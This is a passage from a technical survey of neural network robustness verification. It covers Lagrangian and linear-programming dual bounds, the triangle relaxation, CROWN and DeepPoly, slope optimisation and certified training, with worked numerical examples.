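| (−3/4, −3/4) | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 2 |

Setting both multipliers to zero removes the link between the input and the hidden units, so the bound is 4, the same as from maximising each unit separately. Moving both multipliers to −1/2 lowers the bound to 3. All four bounds are valid. If the limit on y had been 3.6 instead of 2.5, the second row would have proved the specification, and a search could have stopped there.

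No multipliers give a bound below 3. Let m be the larger of |μ₁| and |μ₂|. The input term equals 2m. Each unit contributes at least −2μⱼ and at least 2μⱼ + 2, so it contributes at least their average, which is 1. It also contributes at least 2 − 2m, because μⱼ ≥ −m. If m ≥ 1/2, the total is at least 2m + 2 ≥ 3. If m < 1/2, the total is at least 2m + 2(2 − 2m) = 4 − 2m, which exceeds 3.

The best bound on v* is therefore 0.5, while v* is −0.5, so the relaxation gap is 1. The specification holds, but the dual cannot prove it. A positive bound does not show whether a counterexample exists, yet the implementation of this method by Liu and colleagues returns "violated" whenever the best bound is positive, which would be wrong here. Their definitions allow an incomplete solver to make this error, but a user should read the answer as "unknown".

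The example also shows why the method needs the intervals. Without them, the problem for each unit is to maximise μz + max(0, z) over all real z. The maximum is finite only if μ ≥ 0, which bounds the objective as z → −∞, and μ ≤ −1, which bounds it as z → +∞. No μ satisfies both conditions, so every bound would be +∞.

A second hidden layer brings in the multipliers λ. Feed the two ReLU outputs into one more unit with pre-activation z′ = y − 1, and let the new output be max(0, y − 1). Its true maximum is 1. Interval arithmetic puts z′ in [−1, 3], so zero multipliers give a bound of 3. Now set the multiplier of the new affine equation to −3/4, both λ's to −3/4, and both first-layer μ's to −3/8. The terms are:

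- 0.75 for the input;
- 0 for the ReLU outputs, whose coefficients λ − (−3/4) vanish;
- 0.75 for each of the two first-layer units;
- 0.75 for the new unit;
- −0.75 for its bias of −1.

The total is 2.25, and no other choice improves it. The relaxation gap has grown from 1 to 1.25 because the second relaxation adds error to a bound on y that was already loose.

### What the relaxation has forgotten

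Multipliers penalise a mismatch between the input and a pre-activation in proportion to its size, so mismatches in opposite directions can cancel. At the input (1, 0), both pre-activations are 1 and the true output is 2. If z₁ = 1 is replaced by a mixture with weight 3/4 on z₁ = 2 and weight 1/4 on z₁ = −2, the average is still 1, so every linear penalty is zero on average. However, the average ReLU output rises from 1 to 3/4 × 2 = 1.5. Doing the same for z₂ gives a total of 3, which equals the best dual bound.

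These mixtures use combinations of hidden values that the network cannot produce. For example, z₁ = 2 only at the input (1, 1), where z₂ = 0. The pairs (z₁, z₂) that the network can produce fill the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2, but the relaxation drops the dependence between units that share an input, so its intervals admit the whole square [−2, 2]², which has twice the area. If the relaxation had kept the diamond, no mixture could raise the sum of the two ReLU outputs above 2, because the sum is at most 2 at every point of the diamond.

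Liu and colleagues make the same point about the triangle relaxation, which replaces the graph of each ReLU with the smallest convex set that contains it. Dvijotham and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks, their best bound equals that of a linear program built from these triangles. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows more generally that, for common activation functions, this bound equals that from the best convex relaxation of each layer's nonlinearity taken separately. Better multipliers therefore cannot recover the lost information. One remedy is to relax the units jointly, as the semidefinite method of *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018) does.

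Another remedy is to replace the linear penalty by a nonlinear one, which Berrada and colleagues do for networks and inputs that may be random. For an ordinary network with one hidden layer, write F(z) for the output as a function of the pre-activations, and let φ be any function of z. Then

max over x in X of F(Wx + b) ≤ max over z in the box of [F(z) − φ(z)] + max over x in X of φ(Wx + b).

The proof is the same as before, because the two φ terms cancel at z = Wx + b. Choosing φ(z) = −μᵀz recovers the Lagrangian dual, and the best linear choice in the running example is φ(z) = (z₁ + z₂)/2. The nonlinear choice φ(z) = |z₁| + |z₂| gives a tighter bound. The first maximum is then 0, because max(0, z) ≤ |z|, and the second is 2, because the reachable pairs fill the diamond. The bound on y is therefore exactly 2, which proves the specification.

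Berrada and colleagues prove that some choice of φ always closes the gap in this setting. One such φ is the function that the rest of the network computes from the layer's values. With this choice, one of the two maximisations becomes the original NP-hard problem again, so practical methods need functions simple enough to maximise. Linear functions are the simplest case, and they approximate the rest of the network by a single slope for each unit. In the running example, the slope of each ReLU is 0 or 1, and the best multipliers are 1/2, midway between the two.

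### The 2018 experiments

Dvijotham and colleagues tested the dual on networks with sigmoid and tanh activations because, for ReLU networks, their best bound would only have matched that of the existing linear program. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence of how well the method works on ReLU networks. They also proved that, for one hidden layer and a small enough ℓ2 ball, a simple iteration converges to the exact worst input. This result does not cover the ReLU, because it requires the derivative of the activation to change at a bounded rate, and the derivative of the ReLU jumps at 0.

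The main experiments used image classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), with 300 seconds per problem. The dual bound was nearly exact for changes of up to 2 per pixel on a scale of 0 to 255.

*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) introduced the competing method, which applies to networks with one hidden layer and bounds how fast the difference between two scores can change anywhere near an image. It allows every combination of slopes that the hidden units might have, including combinations that no input produces, and bounds the worst one with a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose variable is a matrix. The program depends only on the weights, so it needs solving only once for each pair of labels, and Dvijotham and colleagues therefore divided its running time among the test images. The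 semidefinite method gave informative bounds only for the smallest network, which had 20 hidden units, and the dual's bounds were much tighter.

This comparison favours the dual in one respect, because Raghunathan and colleagues designed their bound for use during training, as a penalty that pushes the network towards weights for which the bound is tight. Training this way, they obtained an MNIST network with 4.2% error on unmodified images and a guarantee that no attack changing each pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale of 0 to 1, could raise the error above 35%. A change of 0.1 is about 26 units on the 0 to 255 scale, far beyond the 2 units at which the dual was nearly exact. Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge these stronger results and argue that their own method has a different use, since it can verify a network however it was trained. They applied it to networks trained on adversarial examples,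 with no term for the verification bound in the training loss, and obtained what they believed to be the first nontrivial verified error rates on CIFAR-10, though they describe the quality of that CIFAR-10 model as "rather poor".

The second task was to bound how many times an adversary could make a classifier's prediction switch over time. The classifier predicted whether a GitHub software repository would exceed 40 commits (recorded changes to the code) within 250 days. Its inputs were the time remaining and the progress so far, and the adversary could alter them by up to 3% at each time step. At each step, the dual ruled out labels that no permitted change could produce. A dynamic program then found the sequence of remaining labels with the most switches. Because the dual may fail to rule out an unreachable label, this number of switches is an upper bound on the true maximum. Results averaged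 over 100 repositories that the classifier had not seen showed that early predictions, made with little information, were easy to attack.

In the third task, an adversary divided a perturbation budget between two MNIST images to push the sum of the predicted digits as far as possible from the true sum. This is harder than attacking one image because the best division of the budget is unknown. On an adversarially trained sigmoid network with two hidden layers, the verified upper bound on the error in the sum stayed close to the largest error that an attack achieved.

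Later verifiers for smooth activations also divide problems into cases. In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024), each case restricts a hidden unit to part of its interval, and another Lagrange multiplier includes this restriction in the bound. On an MNIST network with six layers of 100 sigmoid units, where each pixel could change by about 4 units, bounds without cases verified 62 of 100 images within the 300-second limit. Splitting into cases raised this to 71, and attacks showed that at most 93 could be verified. On a similar network with nine layers, splitting verified no additional images. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initial bounds there were too loose, possibly because the network was not trained for robustness. Their method is now part of α,β-CROWN, which also placed first in the 2026 competition (Ladner,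 Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

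## Linear-programming duals and the backward pass

Every choice of multipliers gives a sound bound, but finding good multipliers can take a long search. For ReLU networks, a simple rule sets them layer by layer, starting at the output, and takes about as long as one backward pass in training. The rule comes from a linear program that replaces the graph of each unstable ReLU with a triangle.

### The triangle relaxation

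Take an unstable unit with pre-activation z between l < 0 and u > 0, and write t for its output. On [l, u] the graph of t = max(0, z) consists of a flat segment from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and a rising one from (0, 0) to (u, u). Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, replaced this graph with three linear inequalities:

t ≥ 0

t ≥ z

t ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

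The first two constraints keep the output at or above max(0, z), and the third keeps it at or below the line joining the two ends of the graph. Together they define the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Any convex set that contains the graph must contain these corners, and therefore the whole triangle, so the triangle is the smallest such set. Stable units need no relaxation, because t = z if the unit is always on and t = 0 if it is always off.

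Putting these constraints in place of the ReLU equations gives a relaxed version of the original problem:

maximise gᵀx⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ + d′

subject to x⁽⁰⁾ in X, z⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾ for every hidden layer, and the triangle or equality for every hidden unit.

If X is a box or another polytope, this is a linear program. Every run of the network satisfies the program's constraints, so the program's optimum is at least v*.

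In the running example both units have l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper edge of each triangle is t = z/2 + 1. Adding the two edges gives

t₁ + t₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The program attains this value at the input (1, 0), where both pre-activations are 1 and the triangle allows each output to be 1.5. Mixing z₁ = 2 and z₁ = −2 in the Lagrangian dual gave the same 1.5, because the triangle contains exactly the points that such mixtures can produce.

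Ehlers used the linear program inside a complete solver. A search procedure fixed some ReLUs as on or off, and the linear program checked whether any input could be consistent with those choices. If none could, the solver could discard every assignment that included them.

### Why the two duals agree

The best bound from the Lagrangian dual also equals 3 in this example, and the two bounds agree in general. The main step of the proof considers a single unit, whose term in the Lagrangian dual, R(μ, λ), is the maximum of the linear function μz − λt over the points (z, t) of the ReLU's graph. A linear function has the same maximum over a set as over the smallest convex set containing it, because averaging points averages the function's values. So R is also the maximum over the triangle. The formula for an unstable unit, max(μl, 0, (μ − λ)u), is the largest of the values of μz − λt at the triangle's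 three corners.

The function D(μ, λ) is therefore the dual function of both the original problem and the linear program. Strong duality holds for this linear program, so the smallest value of D equals the linear program's optimum, provided D and the linear program use the same hidden-unit bounds.

Dvijotham and colleagues prove the result by direct calculation. They give separate multipliers to the upper edge of the triangle and its lower boundary, then eliminate one, which leaves the three-term formula for R. For the other activation functions that Salman and colleagues cover, the relaxed problem is convex but no longer linear. The usual theorem for convex problems relies on Slater's condition, which requires a point that satisfies the nonlinear inequalities strictly, and such a point may not exist. For example, a unit with zero weights and a bias of −1 always has pre-activation −1, and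 if its interval is [−1, 1], the relaxation forces its output to be 0. Salman and colleagues instead show that a small change in the constraints can improve the optimum by at most a proportional amount, which rules out a duality gap.

The two problems have the same optimum, but only the search over multipliers is safe to stop early. A feasible but non-optimal point of the linear program gives only a lower bound on the program's optimum, and that bound may be above or below v*.

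### One backward pass

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, found a way to obtain multipliers for this linear program without a solver. Their rule is easiest to read after a change of sign. Write ν = −μ and ν̂ = −λ, so that ν̂ is the coefficient of a ReLU's output and ν the coefficient of its pre-activation. The recursion starts at the last hidden layer and runs backwards:

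ν̂⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ = g

ν̂⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ᵀν⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ for k = L − 2, …, 1

Within a layer, each unit turns its ν̂ into ν as follows:

| Unit | ν |
|---|---|
| always off | 0 |
| always on | ν̂ |
| unstable, ν̂ ≥ 0 | ν̂·u/(u − l) |
| unstable, ν̂ < 0 | αν̂, for any α in [0, 1] |

The resulting bound is

v* ≤ h_X(W⁽¹⁾ᵀν⁽¹⁾) + Σₖ ν⁽ᵏ⁾ᵀb⁽ᵏ⁾ + Σ (−l)·max(0, ν) + d′,

where the last sum runs over the unstable units.

Substituting the rule into D confirms the formula. The recursion sets the coefficients of the ReLU outputs to zero, so the terms B⁽ᵏ⁾ are zero. With the new signs, an unstable unit contributes max(−νl, 0, (ν̂ − ν)u). When ν̂ is positive, the slope u/(u − l) makes the first and third entries equal, so the unit contributes −νl. When ν̂ is negative, neither entry is positive for any α between 0 and 1, so the unit contributes 0. Stable units also contribute 0.

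Wong and Kolter call the recursion a dual network because it is almost the same as backpropagation. Backpropagation multiplies by 1 at a unit that is on and by 0 at a unit that is off. The dual network does the same at stable units and multiplies by a slope between 0 and 1 at unstable ones.

The parameter α is free because the triangle has two lower edges, t ≥ z and t ≥ 0, each with its own nonnegative multiplier. A negative coefficient ν̂ can be divided between them, and only the share given to t ≥ z passes on to the pre-activation. With the best α at every unit, the pass attains the optimum of the linear program, as long as the intervals [l, u] are no narrower than the relaxed earlier layers already imply. If a narrower interval comes from another source, other multipliers can give a tighter bound. For example, ν = 0 bounds the contribution of a unit with ν̂ = 1 by u, but the recursion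 never produces this value at an unstable unit.

In the running example, g = (1, 1) and u/(u − l) = 1/2, so both entries of ν are 1/2 and W⁽¹⁾ᵀν = (1, 0). The support function of the square is 1 in this direction, and each unit adds 2 × 1/2 = 1, for a total of 3. The corresponding multipliers, μ = (−1/2, −1/2), gave the best bound in the earlier table, and the backward pass finds them without a search. Both coefficients are positive, so α has no effect.

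The backward pass also produces the multipliers for the two-layer version with output max(0, y − 1). The new unit has the interval [−1, 3], so its slope is 3/4. Its ν of 3/4 becomes the ν̂ of both first-layer units, and halving this gives their ν of 3/8. Apart from the sign, these are the values that gave the bound of 2.25.

In practice, Wong and Kolter fixed α at u/(u − l), the slope they already used for positive coefficients, rather than searching over it. This makes the whole backward pass linear, so a program can process many objectives together as one matrix. The intervals come from the same pass, applied to each hidden unit in turn.

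Salman and colleagues compared this shortcut with solving exact linear programs for every hidden unit and output. One test used an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained on adversarial examples, and allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1. The fast method gave an upper bound of 71.34% on the adversarial error rate, and the exact programs gave 61.59%. For a network of the same size trained with Wong and Kolter's own bound, the figures were 18.32% and 17.24%. All the experiments together took more than 22 CPU-years, so the exact programs were useful for comparison but impractical for verification.

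### CROWN and DeepPoly

The same calculation has a second description that needs no multipliers. Start from the objective gᵀx⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ + d′, which is linear in the last ReLU outputs. An upper bound on the objective needs an upper bound on every output with a positive coefficient and a lower bound on every output with a negative one. So replace each unstable ReLU by one of two lines:

- where the coefficient is positive, the upper line u(z − l)/(u − l);
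- where the coefficient is negative, a lower line αz with α in [0, 1].

The result is linear in the pre-activations z⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾. Substituting z⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ = W⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾x⁽ᴸ⁻²⁾ + b⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ makes it linear in the previous layer's outputs, and the process repeats until only the input remains. The support function then gives the maximum over X.

The coefficients of the intermediate ReLU outputs are ν̂, and those of the pre-activations are ν. The constant term of each upper line, −lu/(u − l), produces the terms (−l)·max(0, ν). Linear bound propagation and Wong and Kolter's dual pass are therefore the same computation.

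In the running example, propagation replaces both ReLUs by z/2 + 1, which gives y ≤ x₁ + 2 and then y ≤ 3. The first inequality bounds y at each input separately. At (−1, 0) it gives y ≤ 1, while the true value is 0.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced this method as CROWN and also derived lines for sigmoid, tanh and arctan units. CROWN's predecessor for ReLU networks, Fast-Lin, gave the upper and lower lines the same slope, the fixed choice of α that Wong and Kolter made. CROWN lets the slopes differ. Zhang and colleagues report that this enlarged the radius within which they could prove robustness by up to 26% compared with Fast-Lin. They also report that CROWN took about a minute on one CPU core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons.

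DeepPoly, which Singh and others published in 2019, came from abstract interpretation, a branch of program analysis that tracks sets of possible values through a computation. Salman and colleagues point out that it nevertheless uses the same relaxation as CROWN and gives numerically identical bounds.

### Choosing the lower slope

Both methods choose α for each unit from its interval, so as to keep the lower line close to the ReLU. One way to measure closeness is the area between them on [l, u], which is

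αl²/2 + (1 − α)u²/2.

This expression is linear in α, so its minimum is at an endpoint: α = 1 if u > −l, and α = 0 if u < −l. The rule takes little computation, but it doesn't use the specification, even though the best slope depends on it.

The running example shows the difference when the objective is −y, whose upper bound limits how low y can fall. The true maximum of −y is 0, because y is never negative and equals 0 at the origin. Both ReLUs now have coefficient −1, so both need lower lines. With the same α for each,

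−y ≤ −αz₁ − αz₂ = −2αx₁ ≤ 2α.

Taking α = 1 gives a bound of 2, Wong and Kolter's fixed slope of 1/2 gives 1, and α = 0 gives the exact value 0. The area rule cannot be used to choose between these slopes, because the area is the same for every α when u = −l. Proving y ≥ −0.5 requires a slope of at most 1/4.

A slope of 0 is not always best, and sometimes neither end of the range is. Consider a network with one input x in [−1, 1] and output max(0, x + 1) − 2·max(0, x). The first unit is always on, so it equals x + 1. The true maximum is 1, at x = 0. Replacing the second ReLU by αx gives

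x + 1 − 2αx = 1 + (1 − 2α)x ≤ 1 + |1 − 2α|.

Only α = 1/2 makes this exact, while α = 0 and α = 1 both give 2.

α-CROWN treats the slopes as variables and adjusts them to lower the final bound. The gradient-based procedure for tightening the linear bounds appeared in *Fast and Complete* (2020). Each round runs the backward pass, differentiates the bound with respect to every slope, takes a small step downhill, and returns any slope that has left [0, 1] to the nearer end. Every choice in that range is sound, so the procedure can stop after any round.

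For −y in the running example, with separate slopes for the two units, the bound is 2·max(α₁, α₂). If both slopes start at 1/2, the bound is 1. With equal slopes α, the linear function −αz₁ − αz₂ is largest where x₁ = −1, for example at (−1, 0), where both pre-activations are −1. The derivative with respect to each slope at this point is −zⱼ = 1, so decreasing both slopes lowers the bound. A step of size 1/4 lowers the slopes to 1/4 and the bound to 0.5. A second step of the same size reaches the exact bound of 0.

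In deeper networks, slopes from different layers multiply each other, so the bound is generally not convex in α, and a search over slopes may settle on a bound worse than the best available. Dvijotham and colleagues raise this non-convexity against the formulation of Wong and Kolter, since D is convex in its multipliers. However, the search needs only one variable per unstable unit for each objective, and every round is an ordinary backward pass that runs efficiently on a GPU. It can also use extra computing time to tighten the bound, whereas *Beta-CROWN* (2021) notes that the original CROWN and DeepPoly bounds are fast but loose, and that more running time cannot improve them.

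Current verifiers still use these bounds. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a verifier that proves a function positive over a box by computing a linear lower bound and taking its minimum. This is the same method with the upper and lower lines swapped. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that α,β-CROWN uses α-CROWN for its bounds before any splitting.

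Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, keep lines with tunable slopes for most units in the verifier Marabou and add joint constraints for a selected few. (Their formula for the upper line has u + l in the denominator, a misprint for u − l. In the running example it would mean dividing by zero.)

### Training on the bound

Wong and Kolter developed their dual mainly to train networks that are easy to verify. Ordinary training minimises a loss on each example, and robust training should minimise the largest loss that any permitted change to the example can cause. This maximum is as hard to compute as v*, so they minimised an upper bound on it.

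For an image with true label i, the backward pass gives an upper bound on how far each other label's score can exceed the score of label i. Wong and Kolter put these bounds into the usual cross-entropy loss in place of the scores, with 0 for label i. Because cross-entropy depends only on differences between scores and increases when a wrong label's score rises relative to the true label's, the result is at least as large as the loss at any permitted input. Every step, including the computation of the intervals, is differentiable (except at isolated kinks), so standard gradient methods can minimise this bound.

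Their MNIST network had two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 channels, followed by a layer of 100 units and the output layer. They trained it for 100 epochs. With some random starting weights, training got stuck at the full perturbation size of 0.1. Starting at 0.05 and gradually increasing the size over the first half of training fixed this in every such case they observed.

The experiments use the same architecture for Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and one hidden layer of 500 units for HAR, a task of classifying human activities. The table compares ordinary training with training on the bound. The attack is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that increases the loss and then returns it to the permitted set.

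| Data and largest change | Training | Error without attack | Error under attack | Verified upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | on the bound | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | ordinary | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | on the bound | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| HAR, 0.05 | ordinary | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
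| HAR, 0.05 | on the bound | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | ordinary | 16.01% | 83.43% | 100% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | on the bound | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

(For SVHN, the running text of the paper gives a slightly different verified bound, 42.09%.)

Robust training tightened the bound as well as making the network more robust. On MNIST, the true adversarial error rate of the robustly trained network lies between 4.11% and 5.82%, whereas the bound is uninformative for the ordinarily trained one. One reason the bound is tighter is that the robustly trained network had few unstable hidden units, and only unstable units loosen the relaxation. Robust training also raised the error on unmodified inputs, which more than doubled on Fashion-MNIST.

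The 5.82% was well below the 35% that Raghunathan and colleagues had guaranteed for the same perturbation size, though much of the improvement probably came from the larger convolutional network. On the smaller networks that the semidefinite method could handle, Wong and Kolter obtained a lower verified error but a higher ordinary error. Training their MNIST network took about five hours on one GPU, which they estimated was 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. The slowest part was computing intervals, which required a separate pass for every input dimension and every unstable unit.

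Certified training later moved towards bounds that take less computation. As early as 2019, Salman and colleagues noted that carefully tuned training with interval arithmetic could reach state-of-the-art verified accuracy despite its looser bounds. By 2025, leading methods typically combined interval bounds with adversarial examples during training and used the tighter linear bounds, often with case splitting, only to verify the trained network.

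## How the input set and hidden-unit bounds affect the result

The input set X affects a dual bound in two ways. Its support function h_X gives the input term. X also affects the hidden-unit bounds l and u, which must hold for every input in X and determine how far each relaxed ReLU can depart from the true one. When X is a disc, whether the running example's requirement passes depends only on how the verifier computes l and u.

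### Support functions of common sets

The box with equal half-widths and the ℓ2 ball are both norm balls, and one formula covers them. Let X contain every point within distance ε of a centre m, where some norm ‖·‖ measures distance. Each point of X has the form x = m + εu with ‖u‖ ≤ 1, so

aᵀx = aᵀm + ε·aᵀu.

Only the last term depends on the choice of point. The largest value of aᵀu over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1 is the dual norm of a, written ‖a‖∗. Hence

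h_X(a) = aᵀm + ε‖a‖∗.

The dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so the ℓ2 norm is its own dual. For the box, p = ∞ and q = 1, which gives the sum of absolute values found earlier. An ℓ1 ball limits the sum of the absolute changes. Its dual norm is the largest |aᵢ|, because the linear function increases most when the whole change is made to the coordinate with that coefficient.

Two papers misprint this formula. The version in the appendix of Dvijotham and colleagues omits m and ε and has a minus sign where a maximisation needs a plus. In the running example on the square, with both multipliers at −1/2, the wrong sign would change the input term from 1 to −1 and the bound on y from 3 to 1, which is false because y reaches 2. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, 2020) gives the best point of an ℓ2 ball as a step of length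 √ε from the centre along the multipliers. The correct step has length ε and goes along W⁽¹⁾ᵀ times the multipliers. When ε exceeds 1, a step of √ε is too short, and the bound can be false.

An ellipsoid is the set of points m + Au with ‖u‖₂ ≤ 1, where A is a matrix. Since aᵀAu = (Aᵀa)ᵀu, its support function is

h_X(a) = aᵀm + ‖Aᵀa‖₂.

If the ellipsoid's axes are parallel to the coordinate axes and have half-lengths dᵢ, the second term is the square root of Σ dᵢ²aᵢ².

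For a polytope with known corners, h_X(a) is the largest value of aᵀv over the corners v. More often a list of inequalities Gx ≤ q describes the polytope, and then computing h_X(a) takes a linear program. By duality, h_X(a) is the smallest value of qᵀη over all η ≥ 0 with Gᵀη = a. For example, add the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 to the square [−1, 1]² and take a = (3, 1). Then

3x₁ + x₂ = 2x₁ + (x₁ + x₂) ≤ 2 + 1 = 3,

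with equality at (1, 0), whereas the full square gives 4. The weights 2 and 1 are the multipliers η. Any η that meets both conditions gives an upper bound on h_X(a), so a solver can stop early, but it must satisfy Gᵀη = a exactly.

### Input sets that are not convex

A linear function has the same maximum over a set as over its convex hull, the smallest convex set containing it, so the two have the same support function. This is also why a linear function has the same maximum over the ReLU's graph and its triangle.

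This is why the dual also works for some sets that are not convex. One example is the set of images x that differ from a given image m in at most k pixels, each by at most ε. Over this set, aᵀx is largest when the k pixels with the largest |aᵢ| each change by ε in the direction of the sign of aᵢ, so h_X(a) equals aᵀm plus ε times the sum of those k values of |aᵢ|. A program only has to sort the entries of a by absolute value to compute this.

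The dual gives the same bound for the set as for its convex hull. Here the hull also contains images in which every pixel changes slightly, as long as no change exceeds ε and the changes add up to at most kε. Including the hull's extra points sometimes makes a proof impossible. For example, the network −max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals −|x|, so its output is −1 at both points of the set {−1, 1}. But the hull is the interval [−1, 1], and the output at 0 is 0, so no choice of multipliers can give an upper bound below 0.

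### Computing hidden-unit bounds

In the first hidden layer, the support function gives exact bounds. A unit with weight vector w and bias b has

u = b + h_X(w) and l = b − h_X(−w).

Deeper units need a relaxation of the layers before them, so verifiers work through the layers in order. Three methods are common.

**Interval arithmetic** starts from an interval for each output of the previous layer. To find u, it uses the upper end of each interval with a positive weight and the lower end of each interval with a negative weight. It does the reverse for l. It then applies the ReLU to both ends and moves to the next layer. The method uses each weight in only two multiplications. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) explains that the method ignores dependencies between the inputs to a layer, and that the errors grow through later layers.

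A backward pass bounds a hidden unit by treating it as the output of a shorter network. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which runs the pass twice per unit, once for the upper bound and once for the lower. Backward passes keep track of the inputs that units share, but they take much more computation than interval arithmetic. In a network with 1,000 inputs and five hidden layers of 1,000 units, interval arithmetic takes about 10 million multiplications, while backward passes for every unit take about 20 billion. A GPU can combine the passes for one layer into large matrix products.

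**Solving the dual or the equivalent linear program for each unit** gives the best bounds that the triangle relaxation allows. This requires solving two optimisation problems per hidden unit, and *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) states that the approach scales badly to deep and large networks. Dvijotham and colleagues point out that stopping the dual search early makes it more practical. Bunel and colleagues solve the problems for all units of a layer in parallel, but must still process the layers in sequence.

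Optimisers that search for the best input to a trained network use the same technique. *DCEmbed* (2026) describes how they use each layer's improved bounds in the problems for the next layer. If the bounds show that a unit is always on or always off, the optimiser does not need a binary variable for it.

A verifier can also combine methods by taking the largest lower bound l and the smallest upper bound u they give for each hidden unit, since both are still valid. In their experiments, Bunel and colleagues computed each layer's bounds with both interval arithmetic and Wong and Kolter's backward pass, and kept the tighter ones. They used their dual solver, which takes more computation, only for the final output.

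The two-layer version of the running example shows the difference in tightness. Its last hidden unit has pre-activation z′ = y − 1, its output is max(0, z′), and X is the square.

| How z′ is bounded | Bounds on z′ | Best dual bound on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [−1, 3] | 2.25 |
| Backward passes | [−1, 2] | 2 |
| Exact maximisation | [−1, 1] | 1 |

Solving the dual for z′ would give the same interval as the backward passes, because the dual cannot give a tighter bound than y ≤ 3. The last row is exact, but it requires the true maximum of y, which is generally as hard to find as v*.

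### How a loose bound spreads

For an unstable unit, the upper edge of the triangle is farthest above the ReLU at z = 0, where the distance is −lu/(u − l). This distance is about 0.10 for the interval [−0.1, 2] and 0.67 for [−1, 2]. If l rises to 0, the unit becomes stable and the relaxation error disappears.

An error in one layer also widens the intervals in the next. If a verifier used [−3, 3] instead of [−2, 2] for both first-layer units of the two-layer example, each upper line would become z/2 + 1.5. The bound on y would then rise from 3 to 4, and the upper bound on z′ from 2 to 3. The slope for z′ would rise from 2/3 to 3/4, and the final bound from 2 to 3.

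With interval arithmetic alone, such errors can grow exponentially with depth. One example is a network whose input lies in the unit disc and whose layers all compute (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, followed by ReLUs. The weight matrix preserves the length of every vector, and a ReLU never increases it, so no pre-activation can exceed 1. If interval arithmetic puts the two outputs of a layer in [0, p] and [0, q], it gives upper bounds of (p + q)/√2 and p/√2 for the next layer. Starting from the exact bounds p = q = 1 in the first layer, the larger bound is 1.41 in the second layer, 1.5 in the third and 17.3 in the 21st, and the growth factor approaches 1.14 per layer. The bounds grow because interval arithmetic allows both outputs to reach their upper ends at once, although no input makes them do so.

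### The running example on a disc

If X is the unit disc instead of the square, the true maximum of y is still 2. Where both units are on, y = 2x₁ ≤ 2, with equality at (1, 0). Elsewhere at most one unit is on, and neither pre-activation exceeds √2, so y ≤ √2.

The weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have length √2, so the support function gives the exact hidden-unit bounds ±√2. A verifier that first encloses the disc in the square [−1, 1]² gets ±2 instead. Both pairs are symmetric about 0, so the upper line has slope 1/2 either way and only its offset differs:

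- with ±√2, y ≤ x₁ + √2 ≤ 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41;
- with ±2, y ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

Both calculations end by maximising x₁ over the disc. The limit on y is 2.5, so the exact bounds prove the requirement and the bounds from the square do not.

Even with exact hidden-unit bounds, the result is about 0.41 too high. Since z₁² + z₂² = 2(x₁² + x₂²), the reachable pairs (z₁, z₂) fill a disc of radius √2. The intervals describe the square around that disc, so the upper lines must also hold at its corner (√2, √2), where the ReLUs sum to 2√2, even though no input produces that pair.

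### Boxes around balls

In n dimensions, the smallest box around a ball of radius ρ has corners at distance √n·ρ from the centre. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, identify this as the reason bound propagation performs poorly on ℓ2 input sets. Its final step uses the support function of the ball itself, but the linear bounds on the ReLUs must hold throughout the box, which effectively allows changes up to √n times as large, or about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 input values.

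The loss of tightness is easy to calculate for a network that sums n ReLUs, one for each input. On the unit ball with n = 100, the true maximum of Σ max(0, xᵢ) is 10, reached where every xᵢ is 0.1. Every unit has the interval [−1, 1], so bound propagation replaces each ReLU with the upper bound xᵢ/2 + 1/2. The offsets add up to 50 and the linear part contributes at most 5 on the ball, for a total of 55. Exact intervals for the individual units do not help, because the box ignores the fact that the units cannot all be large together.

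### A better offset from the ball constraint

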